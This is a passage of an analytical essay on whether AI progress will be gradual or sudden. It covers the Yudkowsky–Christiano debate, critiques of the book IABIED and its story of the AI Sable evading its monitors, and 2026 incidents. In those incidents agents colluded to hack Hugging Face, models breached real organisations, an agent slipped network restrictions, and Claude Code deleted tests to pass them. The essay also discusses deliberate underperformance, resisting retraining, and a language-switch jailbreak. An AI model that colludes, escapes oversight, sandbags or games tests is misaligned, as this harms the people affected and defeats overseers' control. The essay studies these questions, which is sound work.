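A LessWrong member who assessed Christiano's list for the site's 2022 annual review of posts leaned towards Yudkowsky's side, though less confidently than Yudkowsky. The reviewer agreed that experiments can be valuable, but said they are especially valuable when people have a theory for interpreting them and extrapolating from them. Deep learning has no such theory. Christiano had written that the relevant questions about generalisation are subtle and that people mostly don't know the answers yet. He expected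 people to learn a lot in advance, but the reviewer feared they wouldn't learn enough in time.

The reviewer also found a gap in Christiano's argument about concealed abilities. Developers might train an AI in a field with plenty of data and then use it in one with little. The AI could fail on purpose in the second field because it would rarely have been rewarded for succeeding there. An AI might also perform well nearly all the time and act against its developers once, when the damage couldn't be undone and training would correct it too late. Christiano's argument still holds for skills that developers test constantly, such as programming, but it is weaker for skills they seldom score, such as judging when nobody is checking.

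A commenter on Christiano's list suggested a position between his and Yudkowsky's. Even if people learned everything they could from experiments, they might only prevent the embarrassing failures. Fatal ones could still turn up occasionally once AI was strong enough to cause them. In that case gradual progress would give people many critical tries, and they would have to succeed at all of them. Suppose each generation of such systems has a 2 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. Over ten generations, the total risk is

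1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent.

If people learn enough from each generation to halve the risk from the next, the total risk is only about 4 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that more tries help only if the lessons from one generation apply to the next.

Yudkowsky objected when the reviewer described him as hoping to solve alignment on paper. He wrote that theory won't work either, and that guessing the answer is "still impossibly hard" even with some safe attempts on weaker systems. He wants humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before continuing. So he doesn't deny that people can practise on weak systems, but he thinks no amount of practice available to present-day humans will be enough.

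The reviewer supported this pessimism with an argument Yudkowsky has used about rockets. An oversight in a rocket's design is much more likely to make it explode than to make it more efficient. By the same reasoning, ignorance about AI should make people more worried. A partial answer in Christiano's list is that there are many ways to succeed as well as many ways to fail. Researchers can try one approach after another, whereas a hostile AI exists only if people have already failed at a good deal of alignment. This is true during the research phase, but researchers can't go back and change the design once such an AI is running.

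### Collier and the asteroid

The same disagreement returned in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. Collier thinks the book's case for certain doom requires a radical break from present systems, and she objected to its policies on similar grounds. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier thinks this rule makes sense only if the danger is a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter.

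Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (short for the book's title) that one of the most useful things he learned from the book was how little its argument depends on an intelligence explosion. He says the authors deliberately wrote the story so that its AI can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. The book also allows for thousands of superhuman AIs that all wait for the same favourable day. An earlier wording of Collier's review claimed that Yudkowsky considers present alignment work irrelevant. Harms disagreed, saying that Yudkowsky considers it insufficient.

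Harms compared superintelligence to a killer asteroid that astronomers have detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers have already built spacecraft and learned a lot that would help, but they still get only one attempt because a miss would kill everyone, however ordinary the asteroid was. Harms thought that a long, slow period of experience with weaker AI would be good for alignment research, as long as it didn't give people a false sense of security. But a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails gives people experience with an easier problem.

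The comparison shows that people can prepare usefully for something they get only one try at, and it suggests that the one try needn't be hopeless. In 2022 NASA changed a harmless asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, so engineers who had to deflect a dangerous one would have that test to learn from. This is harder to apply to AI because an AI may behave differently once it is able to kill everybody, whereas an asteroid behaves the same way whether or not it is big enough to do so. Harms accepts that the first AI able to win might also be the first to scheme, and he calls this a hard question on which he has heard people argue both sides.

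### Whether an AI can take over depends on the world

Clara Collier answered Harms in the comments. She conceded that "foom" had been too extreme a word for what the book requires, but still thought its story needed a fairly radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems. She said her objection was to the book's certainty, and that she would have agreed with a claim that there was an unacceptably high chance everyone might die. She thought there was a strong argument that gradual progress might save people, and that the book didn't deal with it adequately. Harms accepted that the book doesn't show that death is certain, and said he would be surprised if a reader came away from it with Yudkowsky's level of confidence.

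Collier also objected to how Harms had defined the danger. He took the book's title to refer to a superintelligence that has the wrong goals and is also powerful enough to seize control from humanity. Such a system could take over by definition, but it doesn't follow that every misaligned superintelligence could. Collier called taking over the world "a two-place function", meaning that it depends on the world as well as on the AI, so there is no set IQ at which it becomes possible. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't overthrow humanity on their own. What happens in that range depends on how people, and other AIs working with people, respond. Biologists she had asked about the bioengineering in stories of this kind were extremely sceptical that it would work without many slow experiments.

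This means the timing of the first critical try depends on people's choices as well as an AI's abilities, so no fixed test score marks it. People can delay it by protecting whatever an AI would have to attack, or bring it closer by giving AI control of factories and weapons. Christiano thought it quite possible that armed robots would speed up a coup, but by less than a year.

Another commenter denied that there would be a critical try at all, using the analogy of parents who use genetic engineering to make each generation of children slightly more capable than the last. The engineered people would gradually take over more jobs, wealth and offices, but nobody could name the day when someone created "the superhuman". If AI gained control in the same way, developers could release imperfect systems and fix the faults in later versions. Microsoft, for example, dealt with the hostile behaviour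 of its Sydney chatbot.

Someone replied that the critical try, the first one where people couldn't contain a failure, needn't be the first AGI or the first superintelligence. A gradualist can say that it will never come, because people will be able to contain every failure, or that it will come but people will be much better prepared by then. The second position seems easier to defend, because it requires only that alignment research be good enough by a certain date, while the first requires defences that keep up with every later system.

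Gradual progress may also make it harder to act on what people learn. One commenter argued that the point of no return could come long before any AI takes over. Another commenter on the same post estimated that more than a tenth of the S&P 500's value depended on AI, and counted this among the costs of a ban on further development. Not much of the stock market had depended on AI five years earlier, and in another five years the cost of a ban might be higher still. Researchers could know much more about the danger by then but find it harder to persuade anyone to stop.

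### Whether Sable arrives suddenly

In the book, a company called Galvanic has its AI, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight. It seemed to Collier that Sable gained a completely new ability and desire to escape overnight, then took over the world within months. She argued that if the authors need a leap like that, they can't also claim that their case works without one.

A defender of the book disputed her reading in detail:

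- The book says Sable's thoughts are not unprecedented, because models had already thought about how to avoid retraining in 2024.
- Sable reasons partly in long lists of numbers instead of English, which makes it hard to monitor, but its engineers designed it that way.
- Three technical advances lie behind Sable, and the defender thought recent generations of real models had differed by about as much.

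Rob Bensinger added that the authors had modelled the sixteen-hour run on the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 model, which had just finished a run on a set of reasoning puzzles. He admitted that the story was somewhat more abrupt than he expected reality to be.

Another participant thought Collier was wrong about who invented Sable's new language but still had a point. During the night, Sable develops a new way of organising its thoughts that both makes it more capable and stops its monitoring tools from working. In a more continuous story, these two changes might not have happened together. But an ordinary upgrade could also scramble a model's reasoning enough to break the monitoring without making the model more capable.

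Collier then asked why the lessons of earlier failures wouldn't help contain Sable if it only did what earlier models did, but more intensely. The book's answer is that companies hold their models back with "clever tricks", which deep abilities eventually overcome. She objected that safeguards labeled shallow will of course fail against abilities labeled deep, but nobody learns anything about the world from those labels. The defender pointed to the book's example of chatbots that companies had trained in English to refuse requests for dangerous information. In 2024, users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals. The training had made the chatbots less willing to give the information in English but hadn't removed the information.

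Collier could think of few cases where developers had failed because alignment was too hard technically. They had fixed Sydney, and she thought companies could fix many of the remaining faults if they made it a priority. Another commenter countered that in half an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, he would typically see it ignore clear instructions several times, and that it still tried to pass tests by deleting them. Collier suggested that, on the record so far, people might have little to fear from the technical problems but still "screw things up" through laziness or the pursuit of power. That is close to Christiano's view that the institutions are the harder problem.

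Whether Sable counts as a discontinuity matters less than either side suggests, because a small gain in ability can have very large consequences if it is enough to defeat the monitoring. It is more useful to ask how often safeguards that worked on one model fail on the next. Developers can measure that each time they train a new model, without waiting for a superintelligence.

### How different the world will be by then

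Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed the book's argument and found a premise missing. The book sometimes claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, and sometimes drops the qualification about techniques. Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the qualified claim, but the unqualified one also requires showing either that superintelligence will arrive in a world very similar to the present one, or that the differences won't matter. He thinks the book relies on the differences not mattering, since it doesn't say when superintelligence will come.

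Conditions could be very different by the time superintelligence arrives, which might be decades away. Fairly powerful AI might have been in use for years by then, and researchers would be much more used to AIs that do harmful things nobody intended. Shlegeris thinks this period will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that the book contains almost nothing about it. He still recommended the book to the general public. He also wants AI developers to show that their systems have an extremely low probability of causing extinction, and thinks they are not on course to do so.

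The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar criticism, that the book skips the crucial period when AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. He argued that humans can align a system somewhat weaker than AGI, then use it to help align AGI, and so on upwards, so they don't have to align a superintelligence unaided. He also thought that an AI could have imperfect goals without being catastrophic, for example if it disliked risk and preferred making a deal with people to attempting a coup. MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10 per cent. He wants people to try many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

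In a reply, Bensinger compared this to a ruler who gives his general only one new soldier a day and so believes the general can never stage a coup. There will still be a first day on which a coup would succeed, however slowly the army grows, and tests from earlier days can't reliably show how the general will behave then. He thought a gradual takeoff improved people's chances about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

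The example illustrates the single-try claim without assuming a sudden jump. But many countries have generals who could attempt a coup, and most of them never do. Other officers might resist, and a general who is well treated has something to lose. So the example also supports Collier's point that power depends on everyone else. Whether that point applies to AI depends on whether some AIs would side with people against other AIs, which Yudkowsky doesn't expect.

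Bensinger was equally doubtful about using AI to align AI. He suggested that an AI that isn't clever enough to notice that its goals conflict with human ones is probably not clever enough to solve alignment either. This guess assumes that the two abilities develop together, but a system might be excellent at finding mistakes in experiments long before it reflected on its own goals. Christiano had argued that checking a proposal is much easier than inventing one in virtually every field, so people could use ideas from an AI they didn't fully trust. The reviewer of his list agreed with him on this, despite disagreeing about much else. Bensinger also reasonably asked what result would convince people that AI help wasn't working, since without an answer they could keep saying "maybe next year" until it was too late. MacAskill did not name such a result.

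Bensinger had also read MacAskill as telling governments to sit back, and suggested that he opposed monitoring AI chips. MacAskill denied both. Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had misread the review, and Bensinger added a correction to his post. The correction did not resolve MacAskill's main question. If present work is insufficient rather than irrelevant, how can anyone be confident that it will still be insufficient after years of progress, with help from near-human AI? Bensinger's best argument was that nobody should gamble everyone's lives on smooth progress if there is any way to avoid it. This is a good reason to slow down even at MacAskill's odds, but it differs from the argument in the book's title.

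### The failures of 2026

Harms wrote in 2025 that developers were already seeing "a steady trickle of red flags", but none blatant enough to make most of them change course. More blatant red flags appeared the following summer.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to an incident report OpenAI published in August, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably been responsible. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

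On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests went back to April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

These failures came before any catastrophe, as Christiano and Collier would expect, but people were slower to notice them than the gradualists might have hoped. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved, and more than three months passed between the first of Anthropic's tests and the disclosure. Delays like these are tolerable only if the AI can't do irreversible damage.

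The incidents are weaker evidence about the kind of AI that Yudkowsky fears most, one that would behave well until it could win. OpenAI's agents attacked a company when they had no prospect of taking over anything, so at least some misbehaving systems reveal themselves early. The incidents can't show that all of them do, because an AI that was successfully waiting to act would not appear in any incident report. *AGI Ruin* also predicts that AIs will cooperate against people, and hundreds of agents did cooperate, though about 500 didn't join in.

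Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the company suspended some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to cross what it calls the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) that businesses got access first so they could fix their vulnerabilities. This fits Collier's two-place function, since an AI that can break into unprepared companies may be unable to break into prepared ones. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI had for the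 first time given other models a significant role in supervising a model's training. MacAskill's ladder of AIs that help align their successors is therefore no longer purely hypothetical, though OpenAI's use of the method doesn't show that it works.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned in a 9 September update that a model is not shown to be reliable across settings just because no failures were observed in tests. It said readers should also consider the failures that remained, the limits of monitoring, and findings about whether the model could tell it was being tested. Harms and Bensinger had made much the same point about testing an AI before it can win.

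Another failure followed within two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. At the end of the month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

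The shelved release is the best evidence here for the gradualists. A company found a fault in testing and gave up a valuable product because of it, before the public had access. But the 20 September incident came two months after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and after it had strengthened its controls. Bensinger had predicted this pattern, in which developers patch one failure and carry on until the next one surprises them. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the patches are adding up to protection that would hold against a much stronger system, or whether each only prevents a repeat of the last failure.

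The US government responded too. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump also promised that day never to "stifle" AI. The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the leading laboratories.

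The accord came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for a government. Outside auditors might also have noticed the summer's failures sooner than the companies did. But under the accord, each company still decides whether to stop when an auditor finds something wrong, and a company that pauses has no assurance that its competitors will do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in their story, where Galvanic might discover the danger in time and halt its work, but a less careful company then goes ahead.

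## How smooth AI progress has been so far

What people learn from one AI system helps with the next only if the two are fairly similar, so the size of the steps between systems matters a great deal. Both sides cite the record, which consists of jumps in older technologies, forecasts that Hanson and Yudkowsky made in 2008, a bet that ended in 2025, and a growing number of measurements of AI itself.

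### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress it represents at the old rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly didn't belong to it.

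The researchers examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives. Twenty jumped more than ten years ahead of trend at least once, and 15 jumped more than a hundred years ahead. Twelve, or 32 per cent, had a jump that was large and robust, and ten events produced all of these jumps. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of messages 2,085 years ahead of trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

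Discontinuities aren't that rare, though one LessWrong reader who went back to the study after two years had remembered it as showing that they barely happen. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain them, however, so its 32 per cent is more like an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and rougher count, found a "big" one in 12 of 50 technologies. A trend also has many chances to jump over its history, and only 1.4 per cent of the new data points in AI Impacts' trends were large, robust jumps. Someone who knew nothing else about AI should therefore not be surprised by a jump at some point, but shouldn't expect one from any particular new system.

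Neither of the two AI trends in the AI Impacts study jumped ahead by even ten years of progress at its earlier rate. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet's.

The size of a jump often depended on how it was measured. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous nineteenth-century ship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a trend that was already steepening.

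### The forecasts of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky also made many smaller predictions during their debate. A 2023 LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scored the ones that there was strong evidence about by then, based on whose followers would have been more surprised by later events.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky, clearly |
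| Will programmed AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Probably not | Probably | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can different AIs easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI help other projects? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Do better algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Can a well-designed AI do without most human knowledge? | No | Yes | Unclear |

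Yudkowsky's worst prediction was probably about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. AlexNet succeeded largely because it ran on graphics chips, and for years afterwards the computing used to train AI doubled about every six months. He has since said that human researchers need so much hardware because they can't find better methods. He may be right, but people who believed him in 2008 would still have been very surprised by how much computing AI used.

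It is harder to judge whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right about how much AI would depend on human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level in days without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as evidence for his view. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for narrow tools that learn quickly. Language models' dependence on human writing fits Hanson's view better.

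The post gives Hanson a slight edge overall, but concedes that someone who gives Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw. Its results bear most clearly on the concentration claim, because a single project has more trouble getting far ahead when everyone can use everyone else's improvements. They are less informative about speed, except that an AI that needs enormous amounts of hardware can't grow as quickly or as secretly as one in a basement. A commenter complained that if people still disagree about a prediction after the evidence is in, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. Choosing which predictions to score is also a problem. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, another review of Yudkowsky's record, calls its own examples cherry-picked.

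### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano made a bet with clear terms. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent.

Yudkowsky won the bet. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier, with three former medallists as graders. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, traders on prediction markets had considered a gold that year unlikely.

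Christiano had worked out beforehand how much each result should change someone's relative trust in the two men. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano accepted that it would be reasonable to adjust much less than this, because neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours.

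He also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on people's effort than on gradual scaling. But he listed several reasons to consider the bet weak evidence. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in theorem-proving AI, which has little economic value, whereas his argument for smooth progress is about crowded, profitable fields.

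The result doesn't look much like a jump, since DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points the year before and the new one solved one more problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. But the seven-point gain leaves out much of what changed. The 2024 systems had needed experts to translate the problems into formal language and up to three days of computing, while the 2025 system read ordinary English and finished within the students' 4.5-hour limit. The bet shows that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would reach this level, which is a different mistake from wrongly expecting smooth progress.

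### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky conceded a point of his own in 2025. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* has a diagram with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein close together at the left of a long line. He wrote that the distance between the last two is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". The essay gives no timescale, but many readers, including Collier, took the diagram to mean that AI would pass from village idiot to Einstein almost at once.

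When someone on Twitter called the diagram "completely wrong", Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance. He added that crossing it had so far taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024.

People on LessWrong then argued about what Yudkowsky had conceded. One reader said the diagram was about how far intelligence can extend beyond Einstein's, and that recent AI provided no evidence about that. A critic of Yudkowsky accepted this and apologised for misreading him, but Yudkowsky replied that the critic had been right the first time, and that he himself had been wrong about how long AI would take to cross the human range. A former MIRI employee remembered people there expecting AI to take only days, weeks or months to go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower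 humanity.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders attribute AI's slow progress through the human range to the kind of AI that developers built. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so training takes them from nothing to a roughly human level within months. Progress then slows because the internet has far more writing by ordinary people than by geniuses. An AI that didn't depend on imitation might still cross the human range very quickly. Others suggested that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge, or that they haven't reached the village idiot's level at all. One participant replied that measured progress didn't slow down when developers began to rely less on imitation, and may have sped up.

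These defences could be true, but they apply the prediction only to a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. The simplest reading on timing is the one Yudkowsky accepted. The diagram's implications for abilities far above Einstein's remain untested.

### Smooth on one measure, sudden on another

Recent AI progress looks smooth on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many different tests. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch finds that the pace picked up in 2024 and has since been steady, at about 14 points a year.

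ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve, gives a very different impression. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best AI score of 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the foundation on 3 September, reported a score of 62.7 per cent, less than six months after the test's release.

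Much of the apparent suddenness comes from reporting scores as percentages. A percentage changes very little when nearly every task is too hard for a system, and quickly when many tasks are near the limit of what it can do. Statisticians often use odds instead, which here means the score divided by 100 minus the score. In the table, the March and July results are about four months apart.

| Date in 2026 | Score | Odds | Points gained per month | Monthly growth in odds |
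|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50% | 0.005 | | |
| 24 July | 30.16% | 0.43 | 7 | × 3.0 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 1.68 | 24 | × 2.7 |

Progress after July was more than three times as fast as before when measured in percentage points, but slightly slower when measured in odds. Three results from two companies can't establish a trend, and the first is so close to zero that a small error would change its odds a lot. The test was also new, so there was no earlier trend for these results to break. Scores also depend on the set-up. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's memory of the task.

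METR measures progress in a more natural unit, human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. In March, METR revised the recent figures down by up to 20 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", but METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so a jump beyond that point would have been hard to see on its chart.

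In the data below 16 hours, growth has sped up. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The estimated rate depends on the tasks used. When METR changed them in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), different ways of handling the human working times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a plausible systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

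Even a straight line on this chart may not represent steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If horizons doubled at a constant rate, ability, measured by how hard a task AI can do, rose slowly at first and faster once horizons passed half an hour.

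One unusual measurement ran well ahead of its forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that the longest task Astra can manage without writing out its reasoning first is probably 15 to 40 minutes long. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra was roughly three years early. They caution that the estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all their tasks.

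AI Impacts wouldn't count a three-year jump as even a moderate discontinuity, because its threshold is ten years of progress, which suits slower technologies. If time horizons double every four months, going from one-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, about a year's work for one person, takes 11 doublings, or less than four years. A company could make that whole jump overnight and still not meet AI Impacts' definition. The lack of a ten-year jump in AI so far therefore rules out much less than it seems to.

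Outsiders may also misjudge the pace of progress because they see only public models. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could describe the same period as a single step up at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models rule this out.

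Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Taken at face value, two years of progress in one year put Anthropic a year ahead of its old trend, which is a large acceleration but not a discontinuity.

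Tests with clear right answers may make all these trends look steeper than progress in ordinary work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI could reliably do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR tried to close this gap in a November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AIs had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

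### Whether takeoff has begun

Christiano's test of a gradual takeoff is based on world output, which AI progress has hardly affected. Output grows by about 13 per cent in four years at its usual rate of 3 per cent a year, while the test requires 100 per cent. A reader in the village-idiot discussion concluded that takeoff in Christiano's sense hasn't started, so smooth progress up to now can't show that it will be slow.

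Another participant thought takeoff had begun in a form nobody foresaw, because AI already does some kinds of work better than most people and speeds up programming and mathematics. That may be a reasonable use of "takeoff", but it doesn't answer an objection about the economy.

Kokotajlo's complaint that the test is hard to meet if AGI arrives soon has also become more pressing. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026. It would then have to grow by about 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 to double over the four years to the end of 2028. If it instead grew by 19 per cent a year from January 2027, it would double by the end of 2030. A gradualist who thinks superintelligence is close must therefore expect an economic boom almost immediately, or accept that the takeoff will count as fast by Christiano's test.

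Gradualists can point to the growth in AI revenue and investment. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent in a year. Christiano had expected heavy investment before AGI, and a LessWrong reader who revisited the 2021 debate thought he was mildly ahead because of this prediction and his prediction of smoother gains in programming. But even $725 billion is less than 1 per cent of world output, and Christiano may have been right about the approach to AGI but wrong about takeoff.

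### Observations that would separate the views

The smoothness of AI progress so far favours the gradualists only slightly because, as Alexander noted, the futures that Yudkowsky and Christiano predict look alike until the end. Suppose progress this smooth had a 70 per cent chance under Yudkowsky's view and a 90 per cent chance under Christiano's. The evidence would then favour Christiano by 9 to 7, which is too little to change many minds.

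A four-year doubling of world output would be far more informative. When Yudkowsky and Christiano settled the terms of the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky named such a doubling as something more likely to happen if Christiano was right than if he was right himself. His other examples were ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI, so their predictions differ only on the doubling. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth before the end of the world, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended.

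Each time a company trains a new leading model, testers could use measures they chose beforehand to record how many months ahead of the earlier trend it is, and also record how far ahead of its competitors it is. They would need to include unreleased models. Repeated leads of a few months would support Christiano, while a single system several years ahead of everything else would be the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects.

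Tasks that need judgement are worth watching for the same reason. If AI-designed tests go from useless to occasionally useful to good over several generations of models, judgement is probably another skill that improves gradually. If they stay useless and then become excellent in one generation, along with many other kinds of open-ended work, that would suggest a threshold of the sort Christiano's critics have proposed. Testers would have to give partial credit, because pass-or-fail scores will change suddenly even if the skill improves gradually.

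## Whether AI that does AI research would cause a sudden jump

People directed most of the research behind AI progress so far, so past trends can't settle whether progress would jump suddenly once AI does that research itself. Yudkowsky asked in 2013 how much an AI would gain by using its thinking to improve itself. Economists and forecasters have since modeled this question with equations, and AI companies have begun to publish figures that could be used in them.

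### A simple model of the loop

Let S be the level of AI software. If S doubles, developers can get the same ability from half as much computing. Let L be the amount of research labour. In a standard economic model of innovation, which several recent papers apply to AI, the growth rate of software is proportional to

L^λ × S^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of S lowers the growth rate by about 30 per cent if the number of researchers stays the same.

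If AI does the research, better software also increases the number of researchers, because the same chips can run twice as many of them when S doubles. L then grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning that r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last even when AI does all the work. In this model, then, machines able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would.

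Suppose the first doubling takes four months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 4 + 3.7 + 3.5 + … ≈ 60 months. With β = 0.2, each takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and the total is about 17 months. The model implies infinite software improvement by the end of that time, so it must become inaccurate before then.

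| λ | β | r | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh | Model's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 81 months | 16 months | none |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 40 months | 4 months | none |
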